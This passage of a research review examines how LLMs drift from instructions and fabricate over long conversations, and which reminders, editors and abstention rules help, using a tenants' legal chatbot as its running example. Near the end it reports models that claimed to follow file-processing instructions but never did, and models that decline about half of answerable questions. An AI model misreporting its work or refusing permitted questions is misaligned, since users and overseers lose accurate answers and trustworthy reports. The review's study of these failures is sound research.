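Xiang's analysis implies that, once a conversation is long enough, a prompt must act mainly through the text it has already produced. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar idea in conversations in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*. Their dataset, VerIFY, has 28 instructions that a program can check. Some concern style, such as answering in bullet points, while others forbid a letter or word, or require a fixed reply to a certain question.

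The instruction comes in the first user message, and a test question comes last. Ready-made questions and answers fill the space between them, for a total of 10, 25 or 50 turns, where a turn is a user message with its reply. Half of the test questions are tricky. If the instruction is never to say "green", for example, the user might ask what colour grass is on a sunny day.

Compliance fell as conversations got longer, much more for some models than others. With ordinary filler, Llama 3 70B followed the instruction in 63% of cases at 10 turns, 53% at 25 and 49% at 50, while Gemma 7B fell only from 39% to 35%. These averages understate the problem because a model can obey many prohibitions by accident. Without any instruction, the models passed about 60% of the security and alignment checks, which are mostly bans on words or letters, but very few of the style checks. When given a style instruction,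 Llama 3 70B followed it in 45% of cases at 10 turns and 28% at 50.

The researchers also edited the filler so that the earlier replies all broke the instruction or all followed it. In one version with obedient replies, they removed the instruction altogether. The table gives compliance at 50 turns, as percentages:

| Earlier replies | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
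| All break the instruction | 14 | 43 | 12 | 16 |
| Unedited | 35 | 56 | 38 | 49 |
| All follow the instruction | 63 | 64 | 65 | 78 |
| All follow it, but the instruction is absent | 57 | 45 | 58 | 59 |

For three of the four models, earlier replies that followed the instruction worked better on their own than the instruction did with ordinary replies. In the first three rows, the instruction is in the same place and the conversations are nearly the same length, so fading attention cannot easily explain the differences. The models seem to treat their earlier replies as examples of how to answer. When all of Llama 3 70B's earlier replies had broken the instruction, even repeating it in all 50 user messages only brought the model to 31%.

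This would make drift partly self-reinforcing. If the tenants' chatbot answers from general knowledge once and the tenant doesn't object, the next prompt includes that answer as an example. This resembles error propagation, except that the chatbot would repeat a way of answering rather than a false claim.

### Six remedies and their separate results

Robinette and colleagues' headline result is an improvement of "up to 79%", which applies to one remedy in one model. To test the remedies, they used conversations in which the earlier replies followed the instruction, and inserted a single disobedient reply five turns before the test question. The model wrote the replies after that. Whenever one broke the instruction, the program applied a remedy:

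- "Reinstruct" repeats the instruction in the next user message, at a cost of about 30 tokens.
- "Teach" also explains what was wrong with the reply, for about 50 tokens in all.
- "Rewrite" has a language model correct the bad reply and puts the corrected version in its place.
- "Combine" leaves the bad reply but adds an explanation, a corrected version and the instruction to the next message, for about 80 tokens.
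- "Summarize" replaces the conversation with a summary, followed by the instruction.
- "Instruction Guided Attention" (IGA) changes the model itself. It computes attention to the instruction and to everything else separately, and mixes the results in a fixed ratio of 60 to 40.

These are the average compliance rates over the three conversation lengths, as percentages:

| Remedy | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
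|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 46.4 | 61.7 | 80.0 |
| Reinstruct | 63.3 | 77.6 | 65.4 | 84.3 |
| Teach | 63.1 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 86.3 |
| Rewrite | 63.6 | 52.4 | 61.2 | 80.4 |
| Combine | 53.7 | 73.5 | 61.8 | 84.8 |
| Summarize | 61.0 | 79.4 | 60.0 | 78.8 |
| IGA | 41.0 | 83.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

The 79% is a relative gain. IGA raised Gemma 2 27B's score from 46.4% to 83.1%, or about 37 percentage points. In Gemma 7B, IGA reduced compliance by about 16 points, mainly because its answers were evasive. When the researchers increased the instruction's share of the mix from 60% to 80%, Gemma 7B produced gibberish, a more extreme version of the over-boosting in Guardieiro and colleagues' study.

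Only Reinstruct and Teach helped all four models, with gains of 4 to 7 points on the three models other than Gemma 2 27B. Gemma 2 27B had much more room to improve because, without a remedy, its compliance fell from 74% at 10 turns to 32% at 50, and its compliance with style instructions fell from 84% to under 2%. The single disobedient reply affected Llama 3 70B much less, so the typical benefit of a reminder is probably closer to the smaller gains.

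In Gemma 2 27B, adding a fresh copy of the instruction worked far better than Rewrite, which removes the bad example set by earlier replies. Rewrite should have worked best if earlier replies were all that mattered, so the instruction's position evidently matters too, at least for that model.

Combine failed in Gemma 7B and did worst on the security and alignment instructions. The researchers think the corrections repeatedly exposed the model to the forbidden words. A correction that names the tenant chatbot's invented case could have a similar effect, since it puts the case back into the prompt. It may be safer to say that the last answer cited a case outside the documents, without naming it.

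All of these remedies except IGA also depend on a program detecting the broken rule, which is simple for a missing bullet point but much harder for an invented court case. VerIFY doesn't measure factual accuracy, and none of its tests used a system prompt.

### Prohibitions and positive requirements

Earlier replies may also explain why models break some kinds of rule sooner than others. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) compared prohibitions with positive requirements in 4,416 trials with 12 models. The full paper supports a much narrower claim than its best-known result, which is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with positive requirements stayed at 100%.

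In each trial, a model helped to investigate a fault in a web application. At turn 2, a user message told it to read a policy file with eight formatting rules, so the rules were not in the system prompt. After between 5 and 25 turns, each a user message with its reply, the model had to write a detailed report, and a program checked the report against every rule. These are the results for Mistral Large 3, the model in the headline, as percentages of 30 trials:

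| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with an audit marker | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
| No headers | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| No "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |

The fall from 73% to 33% comes from the ban on bullet points alone. The ban on code blocks also weakened considerably, but the other three prohibitions mostly held. The bullet-point rule combined a positive instruction with a prohibition: "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points."

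Gamage recorded per-rule results for only four of the 12 models. In Qwen 3.5, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, but the model also left out the audit marker more than half the time, even at turn 5. Nemotron 120B was erratic, and it followed each of the three positive requirements more often at turn 25 than at turn 5. Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in these conditions.

For the other eight models, Gamage reports only how often a report broke at least one rule. Between turn 5 and turn 25, that rate rose from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 16% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every report at every conversation length, so its rate could not rise.

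Two further conditions in the experiment added about 10,000 tokens or more of tool descriptions to the prompt. One used descriptions of realistic cloud services. The other, tested only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, used neutral padding. The padding did 38% as much harm to Gemini as the realistic descriptions did, and no harm to Llama. If the amount of text alone diluted the rules, the padding should have done about as much harm as the realistic descriptions. But length may still matter, because the number of tokens predicted failures across all the trials much better than the number of turns did.

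In the full paper, Gamage favors the explanation that attention to the policy file fades, and that this affects prohibitions more because the model has to suppress a habit in every reply. The study didn't measure attention, because the companies' servers don't reveal it. Gamage also considers another explanation, which is more prominent in the paper's abstract for the ICML conference. Each reply that starts with "STATUS:" is an example for the next one, whereas a reply without bullet points doesn't visibly demonstrate any rule. A reply that breaks the ban does leave an example, and Gamage acknowledges that such violations may have steepened the decline. This fits well with VerIFY, where the pattern of earlier replies had a large effect.

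Models don't always break prohibitions more often than requirements. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while solving a second task. Compliance hardly fell for prohibitions, and it fell most for requirements about the end of an answer. Models may be more likely to break a rule when it goes against a strong habit and obeying it leaves nothing visible in the conversation. "Do not invent cases" could well be such a rule, which is one argument for rewording it as a positive duty, but Gamage tested only formatting.

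Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before the turn at which compliance usually drops below half, although none of the three conditions tested this.

### The number of rules

Developers often respond to a failure by adding another rule, and each addition makes it harder for the model to follow all of them. Small failure rates add up over rules just as they do over turns. A model that followed each of ten rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all ten in about 60% of its answers. The model can also become less likely to follow each rule as the list grows.

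Kutomanov measured this second effect by giving GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of rules, each requiring it to replace one word with another. The rules were equally simple and each had exactly one right outcome, so a program could check every replacement. From 642,430 replacements, Kutomanov estimated that the model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit was 18 or 19.

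These figures can't be used as a safe number of rules for a system prompt, because replacing words is simpler than judging whether a lease settles a question, GPT-4o mini is an old and small model, and the test used single prompts rather than conversations. The useful finding is that capacity depends on both the number of rules and how often they apply. A rule about citing documents applies to almost every sentence of a legal answer, while a rule about greeting the tenant applies once.

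*SEQUOR* measures how the number of rules and the length of the conversation affect whether models follow instructions. It has 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, where a turn is a user message and its reply. The rules come from real chats and concern style, language, format and length. An LLM judge, which was right in about 94% of test cases, checked whether each reply followed all the rules then in force. Across 11 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last with one rule, and by 38% with three rules given together. When the user added the rules one at a time, it fell by 63%.

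The last figure exaggerates the effect of adding rules gradually, because those conversations began with one rule and ended with three. But even on turns when three rules were in force in both cases, accuracy was lower when the rules had been added separately, from the moment the third one appeared. The models may have had trouble collecting rules from different places in the conversation. In MMMT-IF, an earlier benchmark that Kutomanov reviews, compliance rose by 22 percentage points when the researchers repeated all the scattered requirements at the end of the prompt.

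Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best in SEQUOR, but its accuracy still fell by up to 12% with a single rule and 40% when rules were added one by one. In the harder cases, it followed all the rules in fewer than 60% of its final replies. For some models, the oldest messages no longer fit in the context window, so missing text may explain part of the decline with early rules. But accuracy also fell by an average of 27% in conversations with frequent changes, where every active rule was at most 15 turns old.

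In some of SEQUOR's conversations, a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even after 40 turns, and then fell faster than it had at the beginning. So a long conversation doesn't prevent a model from following a rule it has just received. A new rule is near the end of the prompt, and no earlier replies break it. SEQUOR can't separate the effects of these two advantages, and a reminder of an old rule has only the first.

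## Rules against fabrication and how well they work

A reminder late in a conversation is only useful if the rule it repeats prevents fabrication. Developers and users have written many such rules, but few researchers have tested the same chatbot with and without one. Those tests suggest that a general order to be accurate does little. A rule works better when it tells the model what to look for, and giving the model a source to check against helps more than any wording. Very strict rules can also make a model decline questions it could have answered.

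### Five kinds of rule

Most guidelines against fabrication contain one or more of five requirements. The examples below come from Anthropic's developer guide on hallucinations, the system prompt Anthropic published for Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small model from 2025), and the user-made protocol on Mythos.

| Requirement | Example | Cause of fabrication it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Use only supplied material | Anthropic's guide: use the documents and not general knowledge | Guessing from half-remembered training data |
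| Cite a source for each claim | Anthropic's guide: find a direct quotation or delete the claim | Claims without a source, and misreported sources |
| Label what is unverified | Mythos: put "[SPECULATION]" before a logical guess | None, but the user can see which claims to check |
| Say "I don't know" | Anthropic's prompt: if asked about message limits, say so and point to the support site | Guessing when the answer is missing |
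| Correct earlier errors | Mythos: "Correction: My previous statement was unverified" | Error propagation |

If the tenants' chatbot is told to use only the supplied documents, it just has to check whether a ruling appears in the lease or the statute, which is easier than deciding whether a half-remembered ruling is real. It can still misquote the documents, but requiring it to quote a passage for each claim makes misquotations easier to catch.

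Anthropic's system prompt lists subjects on which Claude lacks information, such as message limits and the cost of a subscription, and supplies the reply rather than asking Claude to judge its own certainty. It also says that Claude "neither agrees with nor denies" claims about events after January 2025, when its reliable knowledge ends. The prompt for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 tells the model to search the web for such events and not to be overconfident about what the search does or doesn't find.

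The protocol on Mythos requires much more self-knowledge from the model. The model must admit that it can't verify anything it is less than 100% certain about, and must start every unverified statement with one of four labels. It may not write "Studies show" unless it can cite a source. If it realizes that it has made an unverified claim, it must correct itself immediately.

Some of the protocol's wording could produce false statements. One approved reply is "This is not in my training data", but a model can't search its training data, so this would often be a guess. The model should replace a claim that something cures an illness with "[UNVERIFIED] Some users report...", which would be made up if the model knows of no such reports. The set reply about real people is that the model has no verified information about the person, which would be false for someone as well known as Abraham Lincoln.

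Based on one user's experience, Mythos reports a 94% reduction in false claims and no more fake citations. It gives no number of conversations, no comparison and no method for checking the answers, so these results aren't useful evidence.

### Why a ban on errors is hard to obey

The rule "Never invent a case" states a result without telling the chatbot how to achieve it. The chatbot writes both real and invented cases by choosing likely next tokens. If nothing inside the model distinguishes an invented case from a real one, the rule can't steer the model away from the invented one. A rule to correct errors has the same weakness, since the model must first detect the error.

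However, models sometimes do have a usable signal. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, internally register that a question has no solution but often fail to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found cases where such models expressed doubts in their written reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. An instruction could help here, because the model already has the information and only needs to act on it. Without such a signal, the model needs outside help, such as a document or a second program.

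### A rule compared with a separate editor

In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) built and tested five versions of a chatbot that is very similar to the tenants' chatbot but helps consumers in India with complaints. They measured fabrication, not drift. All five versions ran on the small Llama 3.1 8B model and retrieved passages from a legal database before replying.

The plain version had no specific rules against fabrication. The researchers studied its errors and then wrote extra rules for the second version's prompt. This version could give an address, phone number or other contact detail only if the retrieved passages contained it. Otherwise, it had to say that it didn't have the information and suggest how to find it. In legal letters, it had to use placeholders such as "[Address]" for missing details.

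The other three versions added steps to the process:

- EditorBot sent the second version's reply back to the model, with instructions to remove anything that the passages and the conversation didn't support.
- FactChecker had the model split the reply into factual claims, compare each with the passages, and rewrite the false ones.
- AgentBot sent each message to one of three specialized prompts. A "paralegal" gathered information, a "lawyer" gave advice and a "drafter" wrote documents.

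A language model played the customer in 30 conversations for each version, using summaries of real chats between legal experts and the plain chatbot. The conversations averaged between three and four turns. An automated detector then counted hallucinations:

| Version | Per turn, all turns together | Per turn, averaged by chat | Chats with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.82 | 0.79 | 60% |
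| Extra rules | 0.77 | 0.89 | 63% |
| EditorBot | 0.45 | 0.47 | 57% |
| FactChecker | 0.59 | 0.59 | 50% |
| AgentBot | 0.42 | 0.43 | 47% |

Across all turns, chats with the extra rules had about one fewer hallucination per 21 turns. But the average hallucination rate per chat, which gives short and long chats equal weight, went up, and 19 chats contained a hallucination, compared with 18 without the rules. The extra rules therefore outperformed the plain chatbot on only one of the two averages, although Anaokar and colleagues conclude that every remedy did better. The results are most consistent with a very small effect or none.

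The rules also dealt mainly with contact details and letters, which made them narrower than a general instruction to stay within the retrieved text. The chatbot could invent a legal provision in an ordinary answer without breaking any of them.

The editing pass seems to have worked much better. EditorBot started from a reply already written under the extra rules, so the fall from 0.77 to 0.45 was due to the editing. The same small model that broke a rule while writing could apply it to a finished reply, perhaps because comparing a sentence with a passage is simpler than advising a customer.

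EditorBot may have had an unfair advantage, though. Its instructions list contradictions, unsupported information and fabricated details as faults to remove, and the detector's instructions list the same three in almost the same words. An editor that removes whatever the detector would flag scores better even when the flagged statement was correct.

The designs of the other two versions may also explain some of their results. FactChecker kept any claim it labelled unverifiable, so an invented phone number could remain if no passage contradicted it. AgentBot's paralegal only asked questions, so it had little opportunity to make false statements.

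The detector was often wrong. It searched for twice as many passages as the chatbot did, listed suspect statements, rated their severity from 1 to 5, and kept those rated 4 or 5. On chats that experts had checked, only about 54% of the statements it flagged were hallucinations. In one case, it flagged an email address that the user had supplied, and in another it missed a false address for an airline's office.

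False alarms would matter less if they were equally common for all five versions, but Anaokar and colleagues measured the detector's precision only on the plain version. With 30 short simulated chats per version, the difference between the plain chatbot and the one with extra rules is too small to interpret. The editor's larger advantage is more credible, but it comes from one small model and is weak evidence of what would happen at turn 20.

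A separate filter also caught many fabrications in simulated medical cases. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, the agent system OpenManus invented patients' statements or measurement results 728 times, and a filter running on Llama 4 blocked 532 of these fabrications (73%). The remaining 196 still affected the diagnosis in about 70% of cases. When cases contain several fabrications each, a filter that blocks most of them can still leave at least one in most cases.

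### Remedies in a conversation with earlier errors

HalluDetect's conversations may not have lasted long enough for errors to build up. Chen and colleagues tested remedies in KnowMT-Bench, where the model's own earlier answers precede the final question. For their simplest remedy, they told the model that it could refer to the conversation but should "rely primarily on your internal knowledge".

They compared this with three more elaborate methods. In self-refinement, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer. In summarization, it condenses the earlier conversation before answering, and in selection, it keeps only the relevant parts. The factuality score combines the share of the answer's statements that the reference supports with the share of required facts that the answer contains. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B, as percentages:

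| Remedy | Factuality (higher is better) | Hallucination (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.05 | 3.12 |
| One-line instruction | 21.89 | 3.05 |
| Self-refinement | 19.84 | 2.90 |
| Summarized history | 24.05 | 3.28 |
| Selected history | 24.10 | 3.19 |
| Final question alone, no conversation | 22.91 | 2.77 |

The one-line instruction made almost no difference, perhaps because it told the model to rely on its own knowledge, which had produced the errors in the conversation. The instruction would also be wrong for the tenants' chatbot, which should rely on the lease.

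Self-refinement reduced the hallucination score by 7% and factuality by 10%, so the model removed correct content along with the errors. Its answers also used more tokens per correct fact. EditorBot had legal passages to compare with its draft, whereas Qwen had only its own knowledge. This may explain why revision helped EditorBot more, though the two studies used different models and measures.

Summarizing the conversation history or selecting parts of it led to more correct content than asking the final question alone, but both methods slightly raised the hallucination score. A summary can carry an invented case forward as well as the original conversation can, and it might drop the wording that made the case look doubtful. The differences are a fraction of a percentage point, which is too small to rank the methods by.

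Retrieval had by far the largest effect, although Chen and colleagues tested it on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In conversations, the model's factuality was 17.68% and its hallucination score 3.82%. When the program searched for documents before the final answer, factuality rose to 40.19% and hallucination fell to 2.27%. Searching before every answer improved the scores slightly more, to 41.01% and 2.01%.

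The advantage of searching at every turn fits with error propagation, since better early answers leave fewer false claims in the history. Searching with the latest question worked better than searching with the whole conversation, which probably brought in old errors and side topics. Even with a search at every turn, the hallucination score stayed a little above the 1.87% that the model achieved with retrieval and no conversation.

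A rule to use only the supplied documents depends on retrieval to find relevant ones. If none of them discusses repairs clauses, for example, the best the chatbot can do is decline to answer questions about those clauses.

### Telling a model to say it doesn't know

The main tests of abstention instructions use single questions with no earlier conversation, so they show whether an instruction works when it has just been given, but not whether it still works at turn 20.

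Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench is a single-turn test of more than 35,000 questions, from 20 datasets, that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary detail. For example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state its weight. An LLM judge, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, decided whether each response counted as abstention.

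Without a special prompt, GPT-4o abstained on 69% of the questions where it should have, and Llama 3.3 70B on 66%. A version of the same Llama model with additional reasoning training abstained on only 46%. Larger models weren't much better than smaller ones. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current models perform.

The researchers then added a long system prompt with instructions to respond "I don't know" rather than guess when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, lacked details or made false assumptions. Both standard and reasoning models then abstained in more of the cases where they should have.

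This is good evidence that wording can matter, but the prompt described several of the situations the benchmark tests, so a developer who can't predict what will be wrong with users' questions may see less benefit. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix a model's underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

A much shorter instruction had a large effect in a clinical study that was also single-turn. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, put invented details into medical prompts and recorded how often six models repeated or elaborated on them. They also tested a cautionary prompt, which according to Medical Economics (2025) was a one-line reminder that the input might contain inaccuracies. It lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%.

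That caution was hardly longer than Chen and colleagues' instruction, which had almost no effect. It may have worked better because it pointed to the source of the error. Omar and colleagues' models had to detect an invented item in the text they were given, which Fan and colleagues' results suggest is easier than admitting ignorance about something real but obscure. Chen and colleagues' models had to overcome their own plausible mistakes, and the instruction they were given didn't mention mistakes.

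The planted falsehoods also favored the caution, because suspicion is the right response to them. Counting accepted falsehoods doesn't measure how often the same caution would make a model question a rare but real test result. A developer who adds a line such as "The tenant may be mistaken about the law" should therefore also test it on cases where the tenant is right.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) shows how a test can hide this problem completely. It compares three older GPT models with and without an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient. One part of the test has 100 questions with no evidence and counts any response except abstention as a hallucination, even a correct answer, so a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score on that part.

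### Needless abstention

A model can give fewer wrong answers by abstaining, without giving fewer right ones. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave accurate descriptions for 38.8% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30% and abstained on the remaining 31%, while Gemma hallucinated on 59% and abstained on less than 3%. The two models appear to have about the same amount of knowledge, but Llama is less likely to guess.

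Other models in the same test were probably too cautious. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%. KGHaluBench measured the models' ordinary behaviour, not the effect of a prompt, but a developer whose model already declines half of all questions has good reason to test a strict abstention rule before adding it.

A simple calculation shows what strictness does. Let a correct answer be worth 1, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost *c*. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering is better than abstaining when

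*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If the harm is nine times the benefit, which might be reasonable for a filing deadline, the threshold is 90%. The threshold approaches 100% as the harm grows but never reaches it, so the protocol on Mythos in effect treats every error as infinitely harmful. A model that followed it literally would label or decline almost everything.

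Stricter wording raises the threshold but doesn't improve the model's estimate of *p*. If the model gives the same confidence to a real case and an invented one, a higher threshold removes both or neither. *Dr. No* (2026), which compares instructions with changes to a model's internal features, describes abstention prompts as a "coarse global control". They can help with unanswerable questions, but they also make the model needlessly decline more answerable ones.

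This seems to conflict with AbstentionBench, where the long system prompt caused no significant loss of precision. But precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, can stay the same while needless abstentions increase. Suppose a model receives 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. At first it abstains on 60 of the unanswerable questions and 6 of the answerable ones, then a new prompt raises these numbers to 80 and 8. Precision is 91% both times, although the model abstains on a third more answerable questions with the new prompt.

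A developer therefore needs to know how often the chatbot declines questions that the documents do answer. How much a refusal hurts the user depends on what the chatbot offers instead. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model explains where to find reliable information. Anthropic's prompt does this by pointing to the support site, and Anaokar and colleagues' rule does it for missing contact details. The tenants' chatbot could say which question the lease doesn't answer and suggest asking a local housing adviser.

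### Orders to always answer

Developers also write instructions that can encourage fabrication, such as "always provide an answer". These may be more dangerous than having no rule against fabrication, because they can stop a model from answering "I don't know" when it otherwise would.

Kumar (2026) came across this effect in *The Compliance Trap* while studying threats to shut a model down. The study tested 11 models on 291 tasks. The models had to recognize questions they couldn't answer in 133 tasks, ask for clarification in 33, and find errors in a draft solution in 125. Each model attempted each task three times under each condition, always in a single turn.

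Some prompts ended with an order suited to the task. For the questions that might have no answer, it told the model to choose a letter from A to D and not to "refuse to answer or claim insufficient information". In one condition, a threatening system message accompanied the order. In another, the system message was harmless. These are the results with the harmless message, as the percentage of correct responses over all 291 tasks:

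| Model | No order | With the order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 58 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78 | 62 |
| Qwen3-80B | 79 | 66 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68 | 65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85 | 82 |

The first eight models in the table got significantly worse. Gemma 3 27B's decline would not meet the stricter statistical threshold that Kumar used for the main comparison, so seven is a safer count. The threat without the order had almost no effect. The order worsened Gemini's and GPT-5.4's results more when paired with a harmless message than with a threat.

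The effect was clearest in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which recognized every unanswerable question without the order but only 15.7% of them with the order and a threat. Its accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. The model evidently could recognize unanswerable questions, so the order must have suppressed the response. An order of this kind can undo what an abstention rule is meant to achieve.

However, the claim that "8 of 11 models fabricated" is a little too simple, because the figures in the table combine all three kinds of task. For the tasks with draft solutions, the order described the solution as correct and forbade the model to claim otherwise, so an obedient model could hardly respond correctly. The experiment mainly shows which instruction models follow when obedience and accuracy conflict.

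Kumar attributes the Claude models' resistance to Anthropic's training. That is plausible, but results from two models from one company can't show which part of the training was responsible. The resistance was also incomplete. When the prompt contained both the order and a threat, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the clarification tasks fell by 20 percentage points.

For the tenants' chatbot, a line such as "always give the tenant a clear answer" would conflict with the rule to say when the documents don't settle a question. The simplest solution is to delete the line. If the developer wants to prevent evasive replies, they could specify in the prompt that "the documents don't settle this" counts as a clear answer.

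### Whether a duty outlasts a ban

Gamage's formatting experiments suggest that models may follow some positive requirements for longer than prohibitions. No published study appears to have tested whether the same is true of rules against fabrication, for example whether "quote the passage that supports each claim" would outlast "never invent a case". HalluHard asked for citations but had no comparison group without that request.

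Researchers could adapt the design of *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) for this purpose. The model answers questions about a subject for three turns, receives a fabricated claim in the fourth, and then gets a question that tests whether it adds invented details. The paper lists accuracy-first instructions as a priority for future work.

A requirement to quote will probably last longer. Like Gamage's positive requirements, it leaves visible examples in the conversation, and a missing quotation is easy to notice. A simple program can search the lease for the quoted words and reject the reply if they aren't there, without judging whether a claim is true.

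A model can technically meet a requirement to quote sources by quoting a real passage that doesn't support its claim. A text search wouldn't detect this problem, which the references in HalluHard often had too.

Instructions to carry out a step the user can't see are even less reliable. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gave six models instructions on how to work through a set of 50 files. Under the default framing, the models agreed to the instructions in at least 90% of sessions on average, but none followed them in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions and never complied. If a developer tells the tenants' chatbot to "check every claim before answering", the chatbot may well reply that it has checked when it hasn't, which would be another fabrication. If the developer requires a quotation instead, the tenant at least has something to look up.

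A proper test would give one group of chatbots the duty and another the ban, then ask both groups the same answerable and unanswerable questions at turns 3 and 20. It would count both invented claims and needless refusals. Researchers could also remove the quotations from the chatbot's earlier replies in some conversations. If the duty stays effective longer because the model imitates its own quotations, most of the duty's advantage should disappear in those conversations.

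## Repeating instructions during the conversation

A developer can repeat a rule when the chatbot seems likely to have stopped following it. This puts the rule back near the end of the prompt, the same position as the new rules that models followed well in *SEQUOR*. The developer must also decide what to repeat, how often, and whether to leave the repetition in the conversation history. Nearly all the experiments on these choices measured drift from a persona, goal or format, and only one small pilot measured something close to fabrication.

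### Content, timing and persistence

The developer of the tenants' chatbot has three ways to reinforce the rule about using only the supplied documents. A short reminder, such as "Remember the rules in your system prompt", uses the fewest tokens, but the model has to find the rule in text from many turns earlier. Reinjection avoids this by repeating the rule itself. A specific correction, such as "Your last answer relied on a case outside the documents", gives the most guidance, but a person or program has to notice the mistake first.

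The program can intervene on a fixed schedule, such as every eight messages, or wait for a trigger. A schedule needs no monitoring, but it may interrupt a conversation that is going well. A trigger is simple when the rule is easy to check, such as a rule to include a quotation. Detecting invented cases is much harder, as the many false alarms from HalluDetect's detector suggest.

The repeated text can stay in the history, or the program can show it to the model for one reply and then remove it. If it stays, the copies take up more and more space in the context window. If the program removes it, the only trace is the reply the model wrote while the text was there.

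How a reminder is delivered can also matter. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted models partway through a reasoning problem and added corrective text. Inserting the text into the model's unfinished reply worked about as well as having the model try again from the same point without it. Ending the reply and sending the same text as a new user message led to a substantially higher success rate. The experiment covered reasoning problems, not long chats, but it's a reason to send a reminder as a separate message.

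### Three kinds of repetition compared

Leins and colleagues compared these choices most thoroughly, using their simulated students with ADHD. Each student told a friend about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played two versions of the student, one with frequent symptoms and one with occasional ones. The researchers tested six conditions and ran every combination of model, version and condition 25 times, for a total of 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each.

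After every four messages, the same four models rated the student's latest behaviour on 18 items from a clinical questionnaire about adult ADHD, each scored from 0 to 3. The researchers averaged their ratings and added up the items, for a total between 0 and 54. A falling total meant the student was showing fewer symptoms. The study measured only persona drift, and fabrication would mean little here because everything the student tells the friend is made up.

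The scheduled reminders and reinjections came after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. The triggered ones could come after any rating from the second to the sixth, if the total had moved at least about 4.3 points from the first rating. The fifth condition also used a trigger, but with specific corrections written by a separate copy of DeepSeek. This copy received the persona, the last four messages, and each item's first and current ratings, then wrote two to four sentences telling the student which symptoms to show more or less. The sixth condition had no intervention.

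| Intervention | Timing | Median number per conversation | Points lost per rating, from the second rating on | Reduction in that rate | Median fall, first to last rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 2.39 | None | 21.0 |
| Reminder | Schedule | 3 | 1.86 | 22% | 15.5 |
| Reminder | Trigger | 5 | 1.74 | 27% | 15.2 |
| Reinjection | Schedule | 3 | 1.56 | 35% | 13.2 |
| Reinjection | Trigger | 4 | 1.47 | 38% | 12.9 |
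| Specific correction | Trigger | 3 | 0.32 | 87% | 6.9 |

Every intervention slowed the drift, and none stopped it.

The 87% is the reduction in the rate of decline (1 − 0.32/2.39 ≈ 0.87), measured from the second rating because no intervention could have had an effect before then. Over the whole conversation, the reduction in the median fall is smaller, at 67% (1 − 6.9/21.0 ≈ 0.67).

With specific corrections, most of the remaining drift happened within the first eight messages, before the corrections began. The average total fell by 7.7 points, and only about 1.6 points of that drop came after the second rating. Without intervention, the average total fell by 19.9 points, from 27.5 to 7.6. It fell by about 8 points between the first and second ratings and by about 12 over the five later intervals, at 2.39 points per rating. An intervention after the fourth message might have prevented some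 of the early drift, but no condition included one.

Reinjection outperformed the short reminder by 0.28 points per rating. The difference was statistically significant across all the conversations but not within either version of the student alone. For the student with occasional symptoms, reinjection was significantly better than no intervention, but reminders were not. Leins and colleagues suggest that a general reminder may be enough to bring back a striking persona but gives too little guidance for a subtle one.

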